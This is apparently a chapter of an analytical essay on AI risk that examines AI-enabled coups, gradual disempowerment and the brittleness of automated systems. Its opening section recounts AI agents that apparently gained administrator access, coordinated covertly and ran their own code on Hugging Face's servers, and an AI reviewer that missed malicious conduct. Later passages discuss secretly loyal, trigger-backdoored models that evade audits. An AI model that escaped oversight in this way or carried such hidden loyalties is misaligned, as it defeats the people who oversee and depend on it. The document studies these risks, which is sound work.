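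### Staying ahead of the systems

OpenAI had warning before the attack. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage in the software store they were using to communicate. The next day OpenAI began a security investigation, paused some evaluations, worked on the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the store with a fresh copy. It approved a restart on July 7. By the evening of July 8 agents were communicating through the store again, and on July 11 they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

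So the agents' clumsiness produced early evidence, as the argument predicts, but people didn't do enough in response. In the calculation with ten copies, a failed attempt makes people safer only if they stop the other nine. Here, the agents that came after the restart were free to begin again.

Google DeepMind also largely assumed effective oversight in its safety case. It claimed that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that this claim rested on an intuitive analogy, without worked examples or data. The reviewers also point out that developers are actively adding some of the abilities that DeepMind says the model lacks, because a product that understands its situation is more useful. A company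 that comes to rely on AI for its safety work may also let its safeguards weaken before a more capable model arrives.

Some reliance on AI is hard to avoid, because there is too much for people to read. Many of the agents' records ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. METR saw no specific sign that the model had lied, but couldn't rule this out.

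Weak general reasoning also handicaps AI overseers, because a new kind of misconduct is unfamiliar both to the system committing it and to the system looking for it. People can judge such problems better, but in this case they could read only a small part of the evidence themselves.

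## The objection that obedient services still concentrate power

Even if every AI service does what its owner asks, hides nothing and stops when told to, the owner may still want things that other people would refuse to help with. Until now that refusal has mattered a great deal, because nobody can run an army or a ministry alone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation, so that a small group, or even one person, could seize a state, including an established democracy.

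### Why a coup needs cooperation

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. In a military coup, officers take over by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a head of state gradually disables the courts, the legislature and whatever else limits the office, as happened in Venezuela.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won, which is more believable when nobody contradicts them. Some plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

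Davidson thinks that control of 10 percent of the military's forces could be enough to seize power if the other 90 percent did nothing. Keeping power is harder than seizing it. In Ghana, a military government became so unpopular throughout society that it eventually handed power back. Mature democracies rarely face even an attempted military coup, because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be too.

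The report assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers completely. Such AI would go far beyond automation by trained skill, so the report's conclusions don't automatically apply to a world without much fluid intelligence. The three risk factors it identifies depend on that assumption to very different degrees.

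### Machines loyal to the person in charge

The first risk factor is an AI workforce that obeys one leader. A leader may be able to get one without trickery. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to ask that military systems follow presidential orders, and few people may examine the details in a crisis. Human officials can delay an order they think illegitimate, refuse it, or tell a journalist, but the AI systems that replace them might not.

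Trained skill is enough for much of this work. Government offices check tax returns, watch camera footage and issue fines on a huge scale, mostly by applying the same rules to similar cases. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers that they have too few staff to use fully. With cheap AI labor, a leader could use these powers selectively, for example by auditing ten years of every opponent's taxes. The auditing service would have a bounded task and no goal of gaining power, and Drexler's safety conditions could all hold. Reistad claims in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that stable totalitarianism doesn't need general AI. The comment gives no support for this claim, but the claim is plausible for surveillance and paperwork.

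Replacing people with systems that lack fluid intelligence is less plausible in street policing or combat. Such a system might guard a gate, which is routine, but would struggle with a crowd that does something unexpected. People under surveillance also change their habits, and the system would miss the new habits until somebody retrained it. A leader would still need some willing police officers, analysts and engineers, though perhaps far fewer than before.

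Weak fluid intelligence can also help the leader. Forethought would like military AI to make its own judgments and sometimes refuse an order, even when a commander insists the order is legal. But a constitutional crisis, in which two authorities each claim to be acting legally, is very unlike ordinary military work, so a system relying on trained skill might judge it badly. Its designers could sensibly make it stop and wait whenever it was unsure, but it would then be part of the passive 90 percent that a plotter needs.

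Simple rules can replace some of this judgment. Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that large orders require approval from several officials. A machine can count approvals without understanding constitutional law. The leader might have the rule removed, but would have to do so before the coup, when other people could still object.

### Hidden loyalties

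AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. In Forethought's most worrying example, the head of an AI company replaces its engineers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the head. Each generation makes the next one loyal too, until the army buys machines that will obey the head of the company.

This plan needs AI that can do AI research with almost no human oversight. Without such AI, the executive has to let human engineers in on the plan, and any of them could expose it. Forethought accepts that secretly inserting such a loyalty into a prominent system would have been very difficult in 2025. So a lack of fluid intelligence would give some protection, mainly because more people would have to join the conspiracy.

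The loyalty itself may be quite simple. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two scales that Kwon and colleagues use to classify hidden loyalties. One runs from a fixed trigger to continuous judgment of the situation, and the other from a preset action to actions the model chooses. A patrol robot that shuts down on hearing a certain phrase is at the simple end of both. An adviser that works out how to help whoever it secretly serves in each new situation is at the other end, and would need much more fluid intelligence.

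*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats a model's shallow understanding of its master's goal as an obstacle to catastrophic harm. That is reasonable for the adviser, but the patrol robot doesn't have to understand anyone's goal, because human plotters can decide when to use the phrase. Kwon and colleagues write in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that it is already possible to train openly available models to have hidden loyalties that escape audits based only on the model's behavior. These are demonstrations, and an army could also demand access to the training data and the network's internals.

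### Exclusive access

The remaining risk factor is that a few people might have much more capable AI than everyone else. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, or a government could merge them into one project for security reasons. Executives or officials might then keep the strongest systems for themselves. Forethought also expects automated AI research to speed up progress, so that a lead of a few months becomes an enormous gap in capability.

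The most dramatic use of such a lead would be to build an army in secret. AI would do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and robots would build the weapons with no human workers to raise the alarm. This requires a great deal of invention, so it is much less likely if AI remains poor at unfamiliar problems. In that case, the leader's advantage should also grow more slowly.

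Hacking may depend more on practice, as the attack on Hugging Face may have. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the AI advice service that most of the military uses and make it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. This is an ordinary lie, like those plotters used to read out over the radio.

Strategy probably requires fluid intelligence, but human plotters can supply it themselves, as they did in those 200 successful coups. In a mature democracy, plotters usually lack enough people willing to carry out the plan, and obedient machines with trained skills could make up much of that shortage.

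### A state that can do without its people

Power can also concentrate without a coup. Introducing an interview with Hadshar, Qureshi describes Hadshar's view that elections, laws and strikes could survive on paper but lose their effect once large projects no longer need people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an economic reason to expect this. It argues that states and companies look after people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power. If AI does the work, the first reason disappears and the second may weaken.

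*The Intelligence Curse* compares an automated economy to what economists call the resource curse. A state that gets its money from oil has little financial reason to educate its citizens. It needs only enough workers and roads to get the oil to a port. Parents in an automated economy might still prefer human teachers, but the paper argues that the state would have no incentive to pay for the schools.

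The comparison is useful, but oil states have turned out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Norway has put its oil money into a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, whereas the Gulf monarchies, Oman especially, seem to have built welfare states partly because their rulers feared revolt.

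So a state that no longer needs people's labor could still treat them well or badly, but their treatment would depend more on institutions and the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would still be much of a threat, since AI surveillance could find the organizers early and drones could defeat an uprising. AI could probably do at least the surveillance with trained skill, without fluid intelligence.

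### What people could still bargain with

*The Intelligence Curse* assumes AI that can replace nearly all labor. If machines remain poor at unfamiliar problems, employers will still need people for new tasks, which gives those people some bargaining power. Economic models can help estimate how much that power might be worth.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which people or computers can do each kind of work. If L is the human labor that goes into a task, Q the computing power, and α the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work, the amount of work done is

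X = L + Q/α.

A task that no amount of computing can do has an infinite α, but Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task. He calls a task a bottleneck if continued economic growth requires the task to expand or become extremely valuable, and he shows that computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work. Total wages end up at least as high as before AI, but they stop growing with the economy, and labor's share of income falls towards zero.

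Some work may remain entirely human, but the economy can grow without it. His examples include crafts, hospitality and live performance, while he lists policing and national security among the likely bottlenecks. People would then keep the jobs in which a strike does the least damage, and a ruler could do without human workers in the jobs that matter most for holding power.

Automation without fluid intelligence breaks Restrepo's main assumption, because α stays infinite for some tasks until machines have had a chance to train on them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what happens when one essential kind of work can never be automated. It has physical work in mind, but the mathematics applies equally well to unfamiliar tasks. Let C be the work that computers can do and N the work that only people can do. If output is

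Y = A × C^(1−β) × N^β,

with A standing for the general level of technology, then labor's share of income approaches β, however much computing power the economy acquires. If β is 0.3, workers keep 30 percent of all income, and their wages grow as fast as the economy.

This result depends heavily on the formula, which fixes the shares in advance. As computing power grew, labor's share would shrink towards zero if firms could more easily rearrange production to avoid unfamiliar tasks, but would rise towards 100 percent if they could hardly avoid those tasks.

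*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that people will be missed, because growth will depend on their checking what AI agents produce. Without enough checking, the economy fills up with work that looks valuable but isn't. The argument is especially convincing for systems that apply trained skills in the wrong circumstances. But an owner who doesn't suffer the consequences of bad work may decide to skip the checking.

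Workers can also earn high wages without having political power. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds that wages can rise while labor's share of income falls, yet warns that democracy may suffer if workers own little of the capital. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise a related objection in *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo. In his model, workers earn what they add to output, but the owners of AI might become powerful enough to change how income is divided. Competitive wages would do little to protect workers if those owners took over the market.

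### Whether a few indispensable workers protect everyone else

The formula with β treats workers as a single group, all able to do the work that machines can't. If only one worker in 20 could do it and β were 0.3, each of those workers would receive six times the average output per worker. The other 95 percent would share whatever remaining income did not go to the owners of computers. In Restrepo's model, too, only the people who have a scarce skill earn a premium for it, and only until machines can do all their tasks.

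Indispensable workers have often bargained mainly for themselves. Technology companies competing for programmers offered them high salaries, free meals and laundry, which did little for anyone outside those companies. Oil states need engineers and dock workers, but *The Intelligence Curse* notes that most of the population may still gain nothing from the oil.

A smaller workforce is also easier to fill with loyalists. Imagine a government with 100,000 officials, of whom one in ten would knowingly carry out an illegal order. A leader who needs all 100,000 can't rely on them to obey such an order. If machines do 95 percent of the work, the leader needs only 5,000 officials and can choose them from the 10,000 who are willing. Although each remaining official matters more than before, the group is much less of an obstacle.

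There are two reasons for more hope. Nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar tasks will come up or who will be good at them, so a state that depends on people for such tasks has a reason to educate far more of them than it needs at any one time. That reason weakens if a small, well-trained staff can handle most surprises. Indispensable workers also have families and neighbors, and might strike on their behalf. The Ghanaian officers gave up power partly because soldiers belonged to the society that had turned against the officers.

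Such a refusal takes time to have an effect. A coup can succeed within days, while an economy may get by for weeks or months without solving new problems. People who handle unfamiliar tasks are therefore better placed to bring down a failing regime than to stop one from taking power. Even then, they would have to refuse together, before the regime trained machines or other people to replace them.

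## The objection that delegation to services gradually disempowers people

People could also lose their influence without anyone trying to take it from them. A ministry gives its benefit claims to one AI service and its letters to another, a bank gives its loan applications to a third, and each decision saves money and seems harmless. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that enough of these decisions could leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. They argue that this doesn't take "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", because people and institutions following their ordinary incentives would be enough. Drexler's limits on tasks, time and resources would not prevent it, since every service could stay within them.

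### Why institutions serve people at all

Economies, states and cultures give most people at least some of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or by refusing to buy from a company. People also do nearly all the work inside these institutions, which gives them an influence that is hard to notice because no large society has ever lacked it. A government can't treat its soldiers' families too badly, because it needs the soldiers. Officials can use their judgment when applying a law would produce an absurd result.

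The economy works in much the same way. Someone in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and the buyer can usually pay for it because they have a job too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for labor has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. Companies therefore make much of their money from people who earned it by working.

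AI would replace this participation one task at a time, and this could happen without anyone wanting people to lose influence. A firm automates its purchasing because a competitor has done so, and investors prefer firms that can grow by copying software instead of training staff. People then have less reason to learn skills that machines may soon have, so fewer people can do the work, which speeds up the replacement.

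Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but AI makes more of the economic decisions, and AI operations such as huge computing centres use more of what the economy produces. In the more extreme one, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

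### How losses in one place spread

A harmful idea has always needed people to pass it on, so a movement that destroyed its own followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could weaken this limit if they wrote, recommended and repeated much of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and all this became training text for later models. Sydney did little damage, but a few lines of instruction could then bring out similar behavior in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company.

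Kulveit and colleagues largely agree with *The Intelligence Curse* that rulers who need people less have less reason to look after them. They add that politicians might still win elections but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

Governments regulate companies and voters replace governments, so these parts of society can correct one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do harm. For example, the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence public policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it protects living standards, but people then depend on a government that no longer needs them much.

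The total loss of influence depends heavily on how far losses in one domain spread to others. Suppose that each unit of influence people lose in one domain leads them to lose a further g units in the others. The total loss is then 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) when g is between 0 and 1. A g of 0.5 doubles the original loss and a g of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, but in both cases the total levels off. If g is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that g is above zero, but they don't estimate it, and their prediction of an effectively irreversible loss holds only if g is high.

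### What bounded services can do alone

Much of this disempowerment requires neither agents nor fluid intelligence. A service can use trained skill to process benefit claims, recommend videos or keep a lonely person company, and each exchange can end on time. If enough employers and customers use such services, people lose the influence that came from doing the work, even if each service performs only a modest task.

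The economic part of the argument makes a stronger assumption, that the share of tasks left to people falls to zero. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a calculator does arithmetic but people still decide when arithmetic is useful, whereas AI systems can increasingly do both. They sketch a future in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The assumption behind this sketch, like Restrepo's, would fail if machines remained poor at unfamiliar problems.

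Absolute disempowerment would be even harder to reach if automation relied on trained skill, because the economy would still need some people whenever a new crop disease appeared or a port flooded in an unexpected way. Relative disempowerment is much easier to reach, since most people could lose their influence while a minority handled these surprises.

That loss might matter most once general agents arrived and took over handling surprises too. It is therefore one way the period of trained skill could raise q, the risk that follows that period.

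### Getting what can be measured

Six years earlier, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had told a similar story in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguished goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because it has no quick way to check whether it succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

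One of his examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. If C is the number of crimes and ρ is the share that victims report, the police see

R = C × ρ.

With 1,000 crimes and 60 percent of them reported, R is 600. The police can reduce it to 300 by preventing half the crimes or by making the reporting form so tedious that only 30 percent of victims complete it. If the police score a service on R, both methods earn it the same score, and the second may be cheaper.

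People can notice this and choose a better measure. Christiano expected such repairs to work for a while, until society became too complex for people to follow and they had to leave the repairs to AI too. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he added that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AI systems, would oppose reversing them.

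Christiano was describing what might happen if developers failed to build AI that tries to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues go further and expect society to drift even if each system follows its instructions. But Christiano's systems are more capable than the services in the trained-skill scenario. Ben Pace (2020), summarizing the discussion, notes that the AI systems in this part of the story are not "narrow" or "non-agentic".

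The difference affects how bad disempowerment could get. A service with no fluid intelligence could discover the tedious form by testing a thousand designs. But to stop researchers from surveying victims independently, it would have to plan against people who could change their approach, which takes fluid intelligence. Services with weak fluid intelligence therefore leave people more ways to find out what is happening, though people still have to look and then persuade someone to act.

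### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long that can take, even with a very simple automated system. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging" and produced inaccurate results. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the commission, explained in The Conversation that the method assumed people earned steadily all year, which is unlikely for students and anyone without standard full-time hours.

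Suppose a student earns $26,000 in six months of full-time work, then stops working and receives benefits for the other six. Averaging the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights assigns $1,000 to each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300 a fortnight, the student appears to have been overpaid $350 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and gets a bill for $4,550 despite having reported every dollar correctly.

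The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to the trade publication Mortgage Business, the government used it to raise A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The error persisted even though people knew about it. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the scheme survived several inquiries by oversight agencies and many tribunal decisions against averaging. When someone won an appeal, the department still went on sending notices to others. In November 2019 the government announced that it would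 stop raising debts based solely on averaging. Later that month the Federal Court, with the government's agreement, declared one such demand for payment invalid.

This supports the thesis of gradual disempowerment. The method was little more than a division by 26, with no goals or intelligence, yet it did great harm because it could produce debts faster than people could contest them. The case also fits Christiano's account, since false debts add as much to a budget's expected savings as real ones. And the harm fell on people whom the state did not need as workers or taxpayers, at least while they were claiming benefits.

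But people designed the scheme, a minister proposed it as a budget measure, and officials kept it running. In her preface to the report, which the Tasmanian Times published, Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that the scheme had failed the public interest in a "myriad of other ways". Kulveit and colleagues count on human staff to keep institutions tied to human interests, but in this case staff failed to do so for over four years. Human participation may therefore be a weaker safeguard than they suppose, and if so, people lose less when automation replaces it.

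Robodebt also ended. Journalists, lawyers, tribunal members and judges worked outside the department and did not have to accept its calculations. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) then made 57 recommendations. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that AI may eventually do much of the work of journalists, lawyers and judges. If the tribunal had relied on the department's software, for example, it would probably have confirmed the debts.

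### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that gradual disempowerment would provoke far more opposition than its theorists expect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that worsens the loss of influence. People in their scenario mostly watch as they become irrelevant. People have historically interpreted new technologies in conflicting ways and formed movements for and against them, which have sometimes changed what happened. In the arithmetic above, such resistance lowers g, and could even make it negative if each loss in one domain provoked a recovery in another.

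Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Today's movements may do better, because many of the workers AI displaces are highly skilled professionals who may be better able to organize. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike to demand rules on the use of AI.

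Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, though only briefly. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and security forces to use advanced AI to stop unrest before it spreads. They also expect countries that give up the benefits of AI to fall behind those that don't. This last point is the hardest for Jedlička to answer, because it applies even where a protest movement wins an election. He replies in effect that countries will respond differently, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China controls its companies more tightly. Such differences make a uniform worldwide decline less likely, but they don't remove the pressure on the more cautious countries.

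Some people would also side with the machines. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children at home became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak, and used them as a source of security while separated from their mothers. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, in open conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence because of it.

The conflict might start well before general agents exist. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological one, and that is large enough to redirect AI development. On this view, a period of trained skill could be turbulent even if the services caused little harm, because people would be reacting to what they expected to come next. The upheaval might prevent general agents, or it might fail. Jedlička accepts that a suppressed revolt can strengthen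 the existing order for decades.

Weak fluid intelligence in machines would help protesters as it helps people under surveillance, who can change their habits before anyone retrains the machines. But a movement also needs something definite to oppose. A person who received a Robodebt notice knew who had sent it and how much was at stake, and could take it to a tribunal. People get no such notice when their vote matters slightly less than the year before because ministers now rely on AI for advice. Jedlička himself allows that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. By then g might be much harder to bring down.

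### Owners and voters who do not work

An economist could object that everyone might one day live as retired people in rich democracies do now. They do little paid work, yet many of them own homes and shares, and politicians compete for their votes. All capital has an owner, so as long as the law doesn't allow AI systems to own property, people collectively receive all the income that machines produce. Voters could tax the largest owners and share out the money, even without any bargaining power as workers.

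Kulveit and colleagues accept that share ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income could keep people prosperous, but they doubt that these would keep people in control. They cite an argument by Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the aristocrats lost power to other people, and did so partly because their wealth was in land while most of the growth was in industry. An investor with a small share of every company would have kept up with that growth.

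Such an investor would still not direct any of the companies. Christiano imagined shareholders who try to use their profits to change the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. That degree of manipulation probably requires fluid intelligence, but a milder loss of control doesn't, because someone who owns a little of several thousand companies can't follow what any of them is doing and usually leaves the decisions to others.

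The vote is a better answer, since it doesn't depend on having a job or owning anything. But Robodebt survived a national election in May 2019, even though its targets were voters. They had relied on state payments, as nearly everyone would under a universal income, but they were a minority, and most other voters had no debt notice. If almost everyone lived on such payments, a similar error would affect almost every household, and the government responsible would be much more likely to lose office. Its successor would then need people who understood the automated departments well enough to change them, and after years of delegation there might be few left.

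## The objection that brittle automation causes its own catastrophes

An automated department that few people understand is most dangerous when its surroundings change. A system is brittle if its performance falls sharply when conditions differ from those it was built or trained for, and an economy that ran on trained skill would contain many brittle systems. Ordinary mistakes in too many places at once might then cause a catastrophe that nobody planned.

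### Confident in the wrong conditions

A trained system applies whatever rule worked on its training data, and the rule usually doesn't include the limits of its own validity. Suppose a bank's lending service has learned from past customers that people with higher incomes repay more often. If x is an applicant's income in thousands of dollars, the service might estimate the chance of repayment as

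P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.05(x − 40))).

An applicant who earns $30,000 gets an estimate of 38 percent. If someone types an extra zero, the income becomes $300,000 and the estimate rises to 99.9998 percent, even if the bank has never had a customer with that income. A loan officer might check the number against the rest of the form and ask about it, but the formula's estimate only gets closer to 100 percent as the number grows.

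Engineers can add a check that sends applications with very high incomes to a human reviewer, but only if they anticipate the problem. A recession is harder to check for, because each income may look normal even though income no longer predicts repayment as it did in good years. The service would keep approving loans at its usual speed until the defaults appeared months later, and every branch that used it would make the same mistake in the same week. An adaptable system might have read about a local factory closing and treated its estimates as less reliable.

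### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose that ten systems check every case, that each fails on 1 percent of cases, and that harm follows only if all ten fail on the same one. If their failures are independent, this has a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, and at a billion cases a day it would happen about once in 270 million years. If the ten systems are copies of one model and respond identically, nine of them add no protection, and all ten fail together on 1 percent of cases, which is ten million a day.

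Systems that are only partly alike are much closer to the copies than one might expect. Let p be each system's failure rate and s the share of its failures that come from a cause common to all n systems. All of them then fail together with a probability of about

sp + ((1 − s)p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 percent and s is 10 percent, the first term is 0.1 percent and the second is negligible. At that rate, the systems would still fail together a million times a day, and adding an eleventh would make almost no difference. Reducing s would improve safety more than buying more systems.

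An average failure rate also doesn't show when the failures happen. A service that reads hospital scans could average one error per hundred scans over a year by making occasional mistakes throughout, or by getting every scan wrong for three or four days after the hospitals replace their scanners. Doctors could catch many of the scattered errors with second readings, but they couldn't reread everything at once. Brittle systems tend to fail in bursts because a change in conditions affects all the copies at the same time.

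Markets have their own version of this problem. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider what happens to prices when AI agents shop on people's behalf and sometimes misjudge what they want. The mistakes don't distort prices if each buyer is small relative to the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Let σ be the typical size of one agent's mistake and ρ the correlation between any two agents' mistakes. The average judgment of n agents is then typically off by

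σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If a million agents each misjudge a product's value by about $10, their average is off by about one cent when their errors are uncorrelated, and by about $5 when the correlation between errors is 0.25. With correlated errors, prices could mislead producers even though no single purchase looked odd.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying from several AI companies reduces s only if their models fail on different cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032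 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong there, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who bought one to check the other would have had little protection and no obvious way to know it.

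These percentages show how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, not how often they fail on the same question, so none of them is a value of s. Random choice is also a low baseline, since multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong answer that people choose too. But identical wrong answers are especially bad for safety, because comparing two answers reveals a mistake only if they differ.

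AI systems that check other AI systems have this problem. When Kim and colleagues used leading models to grade other models, each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

They also simulated a job market in which language models ranked applicants and each firm interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, each applicant would have about a 0.3 percent chance (0.75²⁰) of getting no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20 percent of applicants got none. Some of this agreement may be deserved, since all the firms offered the same job and perfect judges would pick the same people. But an applicant whom one model misjudges has less chance of being judged fairly by other firms.

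General agents wouldn't necessarily prevent these shared failures. A company could copy an adaptable agent as easily as a narrow service, and more accurate systems in this study tended to agree more on their errors. Fluid intelligence should help a system notice that conditions have changed, but it doesn't make copies of that system independent of one another.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

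Even on easy and familiar tasks, the best current models don't succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that Google DeepMind researchers built to measure this. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

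The exam has 544 prompts, arranged in 136 families of four closely related questions. Reviewers accepted a family's starting question only if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise, and would make a leading model look absurd for getting it wrong. DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

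Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all five scored 100 percent on a lenient measure that allows repeated tries. They averaged 85.8 percent, with a range of 80.5 to 92.4, on a strict measure that requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four attempts. Across all 18 models, strict scores were 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points lower than lenient scores.

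A model therefore needs 16 correct answers to pass a family. If a model that is right 97 percent of the time made its mistakes at random, it would pass only 0.97¹⁶ of the families, or about 61 percent. The actual average is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. Engineers can look for these weak spots and keep the model away from them. But if a firm uses many copies of the model for a task that falls on a weak spot, the copies will often fail together.

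The scores overstate how often these models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so a firm that processes only text may do better. Extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. The exam uses ordinary questions, so it measures consistency more than brittleness in unfamiliar conditions.

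Consistency still matters a lot for automation. If a system gets each step right 97 percent of the time, a job of 23 independent steps will fail more often than it succeeds. Long legitimate jobs are therefore likely to fail for the same reason that long covert plans are.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Tightly linked systems can spread mistakes before anyone understands the cause. Knight Capital's loss of over $460 million in 2012 began with one server. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the fullest account.

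Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code in place. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so on August 1 certain orders reaching the eighth server started the old function, which didn't stop because its counter had been moved.

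The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

Another part of Knight's software had registered that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. Trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

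Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC 2013). The router was conventional software that had learned nothing from data, so the case is not evidence about how trained models fail. It does show how an old routine can go wrong in new conditions. According to the order, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the whole event.

### The Flash Crash

Knight's trouble came from a fault in one firm, but on May 6, 2010, automated traders at many firms helped cause a crash while working much as usual. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Two blog posts, *Flash Crash report released* (2010) and *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), quote the main findings.

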